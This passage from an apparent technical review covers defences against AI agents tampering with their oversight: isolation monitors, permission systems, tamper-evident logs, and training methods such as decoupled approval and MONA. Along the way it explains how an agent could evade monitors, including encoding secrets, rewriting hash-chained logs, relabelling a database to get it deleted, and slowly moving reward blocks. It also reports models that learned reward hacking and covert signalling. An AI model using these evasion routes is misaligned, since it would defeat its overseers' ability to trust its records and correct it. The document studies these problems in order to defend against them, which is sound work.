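*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference monitor meant to avoid this drawback. The agent runs inside its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the monitor runs outside it. All changes to the user's files and all network requests must pass through the monitor, whether the agent uses a tool, types a command or runs a script it wrote. The design also requires that any location the agent writes to inherits the combined labels of everything the agent has read, so the agent cannot make a claim trusted by saving it and reading it back later.

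For individual actions, Kairos applies a finer test. It keeps a set *T* of values that have arrived from trusted sources, such as an account number in the user's request. Nothing the agent produces can enter *T*. When the agent acts, the monitor looks at the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a command, and does one of the following:

- It refuses the action if an explicit rule forbids it.
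- It releases the action if the steering values are in *T* and any sensitive data in it may go to that destination.
- Otherwise it defers the action.

If the deletion company used Kairos and declared its ticket system a trusted source, a database identifier from a ticket would be in *T* and one from an email would not. Text from an email can still end up in a report, because only the steering values need to come from a trusted source.

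Deferral lets the monitor wait for more evidence. In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Legitimate guides also recommend hooks, so it isn't clear whether to allow this one. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue working on a private copy of the files. When the agent saves a new version, the hook tries to send the user's secret key to an outsider. The monitor blocks this, and a separate language model then reviews the record of what happened and discards the hook.

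That model is far too large to verify, so Hempel and colleagues keep it outside the part of the system that has to be trustworthy. It can release only what the policy has deferred, and it cannot overturn a refusal. When they instead refused everything the policy would otherwise have deferred, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

Kairos provides two guarantees, one stronger than the other. The stronger one is that nothing leaves the virtual machine without passing through the monitor, even if the agent is hostile, provided that the host computer and the monitor are sound and no unwatched channel exists. The weaker one is that the monitor releases only the right actions, which assumes that the agent does not disguise values. The monitor recognises sensitive data by matching text, so an agent could get a secret past it by encoding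 the secret first. An attacker's value also passes if it is identical to a trusted one. Only the first guarantee is therefore dependable against an agent that tampers on its own initiative.

### An overseer that reads only trusted context

Kairos labels data as the agent uses it. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the overseer reads. Its overseer is a separate language model, called a digital twin, that learns a user's habits and decides which files the agent may open for each task. The operating system enforces these decisions no matter how the agent tries to open a file.

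Showing the twin only what the user wrote or approved helps protect it, but Rathee and colleagues found that this gives it too little information to set precise permissions. Suppose the user asks, "Summarize my tax documents", and has never had to approve individual files. The trusted record then doesn't include where the tax documents are, so a twin that reads only that record can't tell which files the task requires. It has to guess or grant access too broadly.

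They therefore add a history of the files the agent opened for earlier tasks. This history brings back the danger that the trusted record removed, because an outsider can choose a file's name. An attacker might add `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a shared code project, and the twin might mistake it for a misplaced tax return and let the agent read it.

Pincer hides what the names in a file's path mean but keeps the path's structure. It replaces each part of the path with a code computed using a secret key, so `this/is/path` might become `a3321a/ddd9dd/77a111`. The twin can still see that two files are in the same folder, or that an earlier task used the same file, but a persuasive name has no effect. An ordinary hash, computed without a key, would be weaker because the model may have seen the hashes of common words in training.

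Some decisions depend on a file's contents, such as whether it contains a password. The twin therefore votes three times, and Pincer grants access only if all the votes agree:

*D* = *v*₁ ∧ *v*₂ ∧ *v*₃

For *v*₁, the twin sees only the user's words and the coded history. For *v*₂, it also sees the file's contents and the agent's reason for wanting the file. For *v*₃, it sees the *v*₁ inputs and a provisional policy that it wrote when the task began, before the agent could have widened the task. Text from the agent or the file can turn a grant into a refusal, but it can't overturn a refusal at *v*₁.

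This guarantee follows directly from requiring every vote, and it does not show that *v*₁ is right. The coded history also still reflects the agent's past conduct, so once the agent has obtained one unusual access, that access is a precedent in the record the twin uses next time.

Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on invented work histories for a software developer and a lawyer. When the agent asked for a file it should not have access to, Pincer granted the request in 28.4% of the developer's cases, compared with 49% to 64% for the other screening systems. In the lawyer's cases, Pincer granted 8.1%, compared with 16% to 33%. It also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, about 90% compared with 91% to 98%. The other systems used two to five times as many tokens as an agent with no screening, and Pincer used two to three times as many as they did. About half of Pincer's tokens went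 to the twin reasoning through its whole record at every request, and the researchers expect to reduce this use.

### Permissions for a single action

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits what an agent is authorized to do at any moment. The agent has to obtain a capability, a signed permission for one kind of action on one resource, instead of using an account that works all day. In the paper's banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A policy program issues the permission, and a separate gateway checks its signature and remaining uses before passing the command on. An agent may hand part of its authority to a sub-agent, but the sub-agent's permission can't last longer or cover more actions than the original.

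An agent with a narrow permission can still fill in the wrong recipient, so AgentCap also checks where values come from. The company declares which fields come from trusted sources and which parts of a command are sensitive, and the policy program refuses a sensitive value supported only by untrusted text. The model has no role in assigning these labels. A payment can go to an account in the user's request, but not to one that appears only in a document the agent read.

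Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. With the standard settings, the score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% each time, to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent can no longer write after the second refusal, and the system isolates it after the third. This discourages an agent from probing for gaps, but an outsider who could provoke three refusals could presumably shut an agent down this way.

Kairos and AgentCap report tests in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. The attack columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last column gives the change in the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

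| System, agent model and test | Attacks without it | Attacks with it | Change in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos, GPT-4.1, AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | +2.4 points |
| Kairos, GPT-4o, AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 37.8% | 1.7% | −1.6 points |
| Kairos, GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo (attacker adapts) | 52.4% | 8.8% | −1.4 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 points |
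| AgentCap, GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0.0% | −5.9 points |

The two systems can't be ranked from these rows, because the models and the sets of attacks differ, and most figures come from a single run. Both systems add modest overhead. Each check in AgentCap takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. Kairos adds about two milliseconds to a file operation and increases the number of tokens by 18% in ordinary use and 34% under attack. All the extra tokens are used by the model that decides deferred actions.

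These tests provide little evidence about an agent that tries to mislead its overseer. In all of them, the danger comes from an outsider, and the agent doesn't try to hide where a value came from. The tests also simulate the agent's tools, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos through an adapter. The attack figures therefore reflect Kairos's policy and deciding model, but not the virtual machine around the agent.

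The systems also differ in how they handle stored claims. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not track provenance through an agent's long-term memory, which they leave to future work, so a claim that an agent saves in one session could come back in another without its label. The inheritance rule in Kairos is meant to prevent this. But neither system can correct a wrong declaration about a source. If the deletion company declared every field in its ticket system trusted, including the description that the agent writes, both would accept the agent's own words as evidence. Several of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap used a field the policy had left unlabelled or a value it had not marked as sensitive.

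### Logs that reveal tampering

A company cannot always stop an agent from reaching a log, but it can make changes to the log detectable. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry *e* and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

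Here is a short log from the deletion company, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to delete database 17 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Program refuses because environment = production | 20b9 |
| 3 | Agent changes the label to "test" | e4d3 |
| 4 | Program permits the deletion | 51fa |

If the agent removes entry 3 and changes nothing else, a reviewer will notice, because combining 20b9 with the text of entry 4 gives, say, 9a06 instead of the recorded 51fa.

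But the agent can run the hash function too. If it can rewrite the whole file, it can replace 51fa with 9a06, and the shortened log will be consistent. It can also cut off the last two entries, which leaves a valid chain ending in 20b9. A reviewer can detect either change only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest fingerprint, 51fa, stored somewhere the agent cannot write. The company might send the latest fingerprint to a separately managed machine every minute. The agent could then alter only the last minute's entries without leaving evidence.

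An outside copy shows that the log existed in that form by a certain time but, as Brömme points out, not when the events happened. Whoever controls the sending could also delay it or send only the harmless batches, so the agent should not control the sending either.

Forward-secure keys protect the entries that the machine writes between these copies. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that an attacker might capture, and wanted to protect everything it had logged up to then. In schemes of this kind, the logging program uses a secret key *K*ᵢ to compute a tag for entry *i*. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

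*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ)

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check every tag. If an agent breaks into the logging program just before entry 500, it finds *K*₅₀₀ but can't run the hash function backwards to recover *K*₄₉₉, so it can't change entries 1 to 499 without detection. But it can compute every later key, so it can write anything from entry 500 onwards with valid tags.

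The protection therefore covers only what the machine logged before the break-in. A reviewer also has to work out when the break-in happened, which the log may not show. If other evidence suggests a date, it is safest to treat entries after that date as the agent's own reports. It is better for the agent to have no access to the logging program, as with OpenAI's own transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

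None of these methods makes an entry true. A "backup complete" message about an empty folder would still have a correct fingerprint and a valid tag. A perfect chain can also omit events. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as

*C* = *M* / *N*

where *N* is the number of events that should appear in the log and *M* is the number that do. If the database provider counted 40 deletions and the log contains 38 of them, coverage is 95%, and someone should look for the other two. The company must get *N* from a source other than the log, because an event missing from the log would otherwise be missing from both numbers.

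### What isolation leaves open

Engineers can block only the routes they know about. The 2025 flaw in Kubernetes involved a clean-up process that engineers would be unlikely to list as a writer of labels. Even after the company adds its own facts to every ticket, the agent may still influence the manager by choosing the order in which it proposes forty databases. A manager who has approved thirty-nine harmless requests may read the last one less carefully. Preventing this would mean taking away the agent's choice of what to propose, which is part of its job.

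Isolation also makes agents less useful, especially on longer tasks where several actions are held. With Kairos, agents working on open-ended tasks under attack kept 90% of their usual success if they had to continue past one held action, and 62% if they had to continue past two or more. Rules can also conflict unintentionally. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed their own customer-service policy and found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another prohibited.

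People respond to this kind of friction by granting wider permissions. Rathee and colleagues describe how users approve access to meet a deadline and rarely withdraw it afterwards, so an agent's permissions grow over time. A strict design that employees work around may therefore protect less than a milder one they leave in place. This favours checks that add little delay, though even the lock on the evaluator in Atinafu and Cohen's tests slowed the agents down.

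Shared infrastructure is a problem in many companies, where the deletion program and the agent may run in the same cloud account and one administrator's password may be enough to change both. Kairos assumes that the host computer has not been compromised, and AgentCap assumes that nobody can reach its signing keys, but an agent that maintains servers might have access to both. Brömme recommends that operations, record-keeping and auditing report to different managers, because evidence is weaker when the observed agents and the evidence system are under the same control. Small teams can get some of the benefit from separate keys, an outside auditor or an observer with read-only access.

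The company also has to restrict who can change these controls. It can bar the agent from editing labels, but an administrator can restore the permission, and someone else appoints the administrators. The Anderson panel faced the same problem, because a programmer could hide a trap door (a secret way past the checks) in the operating system or in the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. The panel concluded that everyone who designed or maintained the security parts needed a full clearance, and that those parts should therefore be concentrated in one or a few modules.

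That advice shortens the list of people whom everyone else has to trust, though it does not end the regress. It also suggests that, at companies whose agents write code, someone outside the agent's influence should carefully review any changes the agent makes to the deletion program, the backup program or the script that sets labels. An agent that can make those changes is, in effect, one of the people Anderson wanted to clear, and without that review it has a way to reach every input in the table.

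### Does isolation still work against more capable agents?

Everitt and colleagues accept that designers can isolate or encrypt the process that produces an agent's reward, but do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents that have no reason to tamper.

The Hugging Face incident gives this doubt some support, because the agents got around the measures meant to keep them apart. But isolation also worked in the same incident, since METR found no successful change to earlier transcript entries despite frequent attempts. Scale may partly explain the difference. Keeping thousands of agents apart while they use networks and shared services requires closing many routes, while a log that only one program can write to has few routes to close.

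Some defences also weaken less than others as agents become more capable. Better planning does not make it practical for an agent to guess a signing key, but it might help the agent steal the key or persuade an administrator to hand it over. Strong cryptography alone therefore does not answer the concern raised by Everitt and colleagues, which is a reason to spend effort on protecting the people and programs that hold the keys.

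Everitt and colleagues' results on removing the incentive depend on assumptions that they say may not fully hold in many contexts. One is that the agent's reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. That fails if, for example, others can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Their analysis also covers what a training objective rewards, but not whether the trained system ends up pursuing that objective.

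The boundary that isolates an agent in Kairos works the same way whether the agent is following an attacker's instructions, pursuing its own goal or making a mistake. It depends on assumptions about computers and permissions, which engineers can inspect, though never completely. Assumptions about what an agent is trying to obtain are much harder to check at present.

The two approaches are likely to fail in different circumstances. Isolation fails when an agent finds a way to reach the inputs that nobody blocked, which becomes more likely as agents improve. Incentive-based designs fail when their description of the agent or its surroundings is wrong, which can happen as easily with a weak agent as with a strong one. For the agents that companies use now, isolating the inputs seems the better first step, because it does not require knowing why an agent might tamper with them. Everitt and colleagues'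 doubt is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone.

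## Training objectives that remove the gain from tampering

Designers can isolate an agent from its overseer's inputs, or they can leave it able to tamper but train it on an objective under which tampering gains it nothing. In the earlier inequality, this would make the gain, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V*, zero or negative. Everitt and colleagues analyse several such objectives. Some protect the scoring rule and others protect the information it receives, so an agent that can tamper with both needs a combination of the two kinds.

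### Scoring plans by the present rule

If *R*ₜ is the reward function in force at time *t* and *S*ₜ is the state of the world, a standard reinforcement learner maximises the sum over all future steps of

*R*ₜ(*S*ₜ)

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, and proposed that they judge plans by the function they have now. At time *n*, such an agent maximises the sum of

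*R*ₙ(*S*ₜ)

Everitt and colleagues use the term current-reward-function optimisation for having an agent score plans by its initial reward rule, even if a plan would change that rule. In a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, the initial rule gives +1 for having the rock in the goal area and −1 for having the diamond there. A standard agent gains by flipping the setting for the diamond's reward and bringing in both stones. An agent that scores plans by the initial rule values that outcome at 1 − 1 = 0 and values bringing in only the rock at 1, so it gains nothing by flipping the setting.

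The function may still change, for example if the user corrects it, and the agent's goal then changes too. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then push them out to make room for diamonds. How it behaves before the change depends on whether it takes such changes into account when planning.

One form of the agent foresees that it will later act on whatever reward function is in force at the time, so it has a reason to preserve its present function and keep its later actions serving its present goal. In the grid, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the squares that alter the settings. Avoiding the user still counts as reward function tampering. This form suits a designer who is confident in the function and mainly wants to protect it from accidents.

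The other form plans as though it will choose all its future actions by its current function, whatever happens. Changing the function therefore doesn't affect the value of any plan, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a change. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and after the correction it gathers diamonds as intended. But it wouldn't make a detour to be corrected either, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would presumably keep gathering rocks.

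Both results assume that the function is private, in the sense given earlier, and that it scores the state of the world rather than itself. The preserving form also needs the function to carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Neither form protects the function's inputs. If the deletion company's present rule gives a point for every deletion of a database labeled "test", a plan to relabel a live database as "test" and then delete it scores well under that rule.

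### Learning what the user wants

An agent that is indifferent to corrections cannot plan for them, so Everitt and colleagues consider agents that expect to learn more about their goal but cannot gain by influencing what they learn.

A direct learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that reward. It cannot change the intended reward, because that is a fact about what the user wants. Under assumptions like those above, its only reason to influence the user's messages is to make them more informative. In the grid, if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would not revise its estimate of the reward based on what an untrustworthy source told it.

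The difficulty is knowing which sources to trust. The agent needs a model of how likely the user is to send each message under each possible goal. Because the agent never observes the intended reward, it cannot learn this model from experience, so the designer has to specify it. A common choice assumes that users pursue the task roughly rationally, but a message the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption. If the model is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a correction it should have accepted. Even with a correct model, an agent that wants information might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

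A counterfactual agent does not need such a model. It maximises the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Stepping on the settings squares would change its actual reward function but not the hypothetical one, so the agent would gain nothing from it.

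To make this prediction, the agent must be able to learn how users respond, and those users must respond the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the deletion agent's safe policy is to read records and delete nothing. If an engineer tightens the scoring rule because of a bad deletion, the agent could disregard the change, since the bad deletion would not have happened under the safe policy.

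Everitt and colleagues suggest making such agents indifferent to changes in the learning process. The agent could then plan for corrections, and if its learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that returned the current reward function. Both kinds of learning can require a lot of computation.

### Protecting the inputs

In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, the reward rule is correct, but the agent can cover its view with false pictures. One solution is to base rewards on the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of its latest view. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, a reward function can reward only agents that have followed that sequence. In the grid, that function would reward an agent that steps up, then right, and then stops.

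Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is hardly practical, because a designer who knew the right sequence could program it directly. A more useful function would identify a finished task from any history, but it is hard to design because the agent can influence its observations. History-based rewards also fail to protect the reward function itself, since the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. In the deletion case, the company could withhold points whenever the history contains an edit to a label. But in a real system that history is a log, so the company would have to protect it like any other oversight input.

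The other solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base rewards on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds can still know that the real diamond has not moved. In the grid, the agent has a good reason to keep track of the real stones. It can later clear the fakes from its view, and a model with the wrong positions for the real stones would then predict the wrong observations.

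A reward function that scores an agent's beliefs depends on how the agent's predictive model stores them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. As with changes to its reward function, an agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may try to preserve the current one, which could mean resisting further training. The agent has no reason to influence the model if it ignores those changes when planning.

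Even the indifferent form is safe only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads some of them, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering those belief states. The beliefs of a large neural network are spread over many numbers that no designer chose, so reading them correctly is much harder than in a grid. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because its beliefs cannot contain information it never received.

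Everitt and colleagues recommend combining belief-based rewards with the indifferent form of current-reward-function optimisation. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. These results apply to optimal agents and do not show how closely ordinary training would approximate one.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs only a small change to standard training. The agents learn from approval, meaning the overseer's judgement of an action, including its long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step, which is called myopic optimisation.

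Approval does not prevent tampering by itself. If an agent takes an action that inflates its feedback, and the feedback is about that same action, training will reinforce the tampering. One remedy would be for the agent to describe each action to a person and wait for a score before acting, so that the action could not affect its own score. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

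1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the probabilities with which it chooses actions. It will take one of them, *A*, and ask about the other, *K*.
2. It takes *A*, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
3. The overseer judges *K*, and the agent receives that judgement plus any corruption.
4. Training makes *K* more or less likely, depending on the feedback.

Suppose an agent chooses honest work or tampering with equal probability. Honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but taking the tampering action adds 5 to whatever feedback the overseer gives. With ordinary feedback, honest work scores 1 and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled feedback, the scores are:

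| Action the agent asks about | Score if it works honestly | Score if it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Tampering | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Tampering inflates the feedback, but it raises the scores of both queries equally, so honest work still scores 1 higher whatever the probability of tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for corruption that adds the same amount regardless of the query. On average, such a bonus does not change the direction of training, because the action probabilities must sum to 1 and so cannot all increase.

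The result depends on that assumption. If tampering instead added 5 only when the query is about tampering, honest work would score 1 in every case, while tampering would score 0 half the time and 5 the other half. Tampering would then average 2.5, more than honest work, so the method would train the agent to tamper.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. At the deletion company, an agent that altered the scale of a rating form would raise every score alike, but one that added a page to the company wiki describing relabelling as normal practice would raise the score for relabelling in particular. This second kind of influence seems at least as likely when the overseer is a person or a language model.

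How often the agent already tampers also matters. If it tampers with probability *p*, a query about tampering scores 5*p* on average in this second case, while honest work scores 1. Training therefore discourages tampering when *p* is below 20% and encourages it when *p* is higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

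The action the agent takes and the one it asks about must also stay independent throughout training. This is difficult because an agent whose policy drifts towards tampering both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated feedback. This misleads Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Uesato and colleagues correct for it by giving more weight to feedback on actions the agent rarely asks about. They tested this on a problem with two actions, much like the example above. The agent's estimates favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the corrected method, 15 with the uncorrected one and none with ordinary approval.

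### Tests with movable feedback

Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiments in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab has no protected reward channel. It stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which an agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

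In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. A neural network trained on secure rewards served as the overseer and did not penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

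| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards from a secure channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

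With policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement over standard rewards came from myopic approval, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks, and tampered only when collecting apples brought them close. Adding decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering.

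The tampering detector had caught every episode with tampering when tested on a separate agent. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against it, ending the episode whenever it fired, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. History-based rewards could fail in the same way, since a reward that depends on detecting tampering in a history encourages the agent to find ways of tampering that go undetected.

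These results come from two training runs per method and a simulated overseer that could judge any action instantly. A person would find decoupled approval harder to give, because it involves judging actions that the agent does not take and whose effects nobody sees. In a second task, where the overseer did disapprove of tampering, every approval method, with or without decoupling, kept tampering to between 1% and 3%. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary when the overseer recognises tampering, and is mainly useful when the overseer misses it.

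### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply myopic approval to language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Like the approval agents in REALab, a MONA agent learns from feedback on the action it takes, and training considers only that step. It maximises

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually follows.

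Suppose the deletion agent relabels a live database and then requests its deletion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the deletion also reinforces the relabelling that made it possible. Under MONA, the reward for the relabelling depends only on the overseer's assessment of it at the time. If the overseer sees no use for the relabelling, training does not encourage it, even if the overseer never suspects the agent's plan.

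Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for example by making that action look better than it is. MONA therefore addresses reward hacks that need several steps. If the agent relabelled and deleted the database with a single command, MONA would offer no special protection. Tampering that benefits the agent within one step can remain, as it did in REALab, where ordinary approval had tampering rates of 18% and 26%.

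Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. An overseer scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received the same feedback and earned a lower training score, but its code did better on thorough hidden tests.

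In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

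One experiment suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to convey nationality through tone instead of stating it. The researchers had reversed the penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed both boxes in 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did this, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

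Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it did not, so the test could not show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### The price of foresight

A MONA agent learns only plans whose steps look useful to its overseer, so it will miss good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. MONA finds the best policy if the overseer has perfect foresight, and the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how that expert would continue. In practice, though, a MONA agent will usually earn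 less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way.

Letting an overseer look at results to improve its foresight brings back the incentive to tamper. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the outcome of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered that copy to decide by nationality. Approval must therefore depend on whether a step seems sensible, not on how it turns out. This is hard to do with coding agents, because their work is usually judged by whether it passes tests.

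Designers also have to choose the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. Their language-model tests had only two steps per episode. An agent on a long task may take hundreds, and the overseer would have to assess the future usefulness of each step.

Approval from a fallible program may be too weak to train a useful agent. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera grid with classifiers that estimated whether an action was part of intended behaviour or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has little chance to cheat. The runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most configurations had only one run, so they do not show whether longer training would have restored the agent's ability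 or its cheating.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead, because they considered those systems' capacity for harm limited. The Hugging Face incident has since weakened that reason for waiting. A company could start narrowly, for example by applying MONA only to steps where an agent writes tests, labels or summaries that an overseer will rely on.

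### What an objective rewards and what an agent learns

The proofs about decoupled approval and MONA, like the results of Everitt and colleagues, concern what an objective rewards, not what the trained system comes to pursue. Turner objects that training with reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. For the same reason, training with an objective that gives no reason to tamper may still produce an agent that tampers.

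A language model may have learned to tamper before this training begins. An objective that is indifferent to tampering might not remove the habit, because it does not penalise tampering. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA could remove such a habit. In the camera grid, an agent that started with a policy of always cheating learned to do the task properly. However, the approval in that experiment came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so training actively favoured honest behaviour. An overseer that did not know what honest behaviour looked like could not favour it in the same way.

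Training an agent on single steps does not guarantee that it will plan only one step ahead. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A model that had learned to plan in other training could carry out a long plan to tamper as long as each step looked acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes the incentive for such plans but does not rule them out. They add that a model might pursue them because of a "character" that its developers had instilled by other means.

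The experiments do not show how likely this is, because they tested agents on the same kinds of task, with the same ways to tamper, as in training. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper after training in which good checks had prevented it from tampering. A direct test would be to train one agent with ordinary rewards and another with decoupled approval or MONA, then give both an unfamiliar way to falsify a record that was keeping them from finishing a task. The deletion company could do this by training the agents with labels locked, then unlocking the labels on a copy of the system that no customer used. Until an agent has passed tests like that, the company has good reason to keep the labels locked, whatever training objective it used.

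## Judging from records the agent may have altered

Neither locked records nor better training objectives can rule out tampering, so overseers also need ways to judge an agent from records it may have altered. Such a record is less useful the more likely it is to look the same when the facts are different.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose one in ten of the deletion agent's requests is unsafe, and an automatic check passes 95% of the safe requests and 5% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 855 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the chance that a passed request is unsafe is

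*P*(unsafe | pass) = 5 / (855 + 5) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose the agent can turn 80% of the failures on unsafe requests into passes. It changes 76 of the 95 failures, so 81 unsafe requests pass, and the chance that a passing request is unsafe rises to 81 / (855 + 81), or about 8.7%. The overseer already knew that 10% of requests were unsafe, so a pass now provides very little information. The table shows what happens when the company adds a second check with the same original error rates and approves only requests that pass both.

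| Checks | Safe requests that pass | Unsafe requests that pass | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with no tampering | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| One, which the agent can alter | 855 | 81 | 8.7% |
| A second, out of the agent's reach | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| A second, which the agent alters separately | 812 | 66 | 7.5% |
| A second, which the same trick alters | 812 | 80 | 9.0% |

A check is informative to the extent that safe requests pass it more often than unsafe ones. Safe requests are 19 times as likely as unsafe ones to pass an untouched check, but only about 1.2 times as likely to pass an altered one. If one trick alters both checks, a request that passes the second is slightly more likely to be unsafe than it seemed after the first, because the second check wrongly fails some safe requests but almost no requests where the trick was used.

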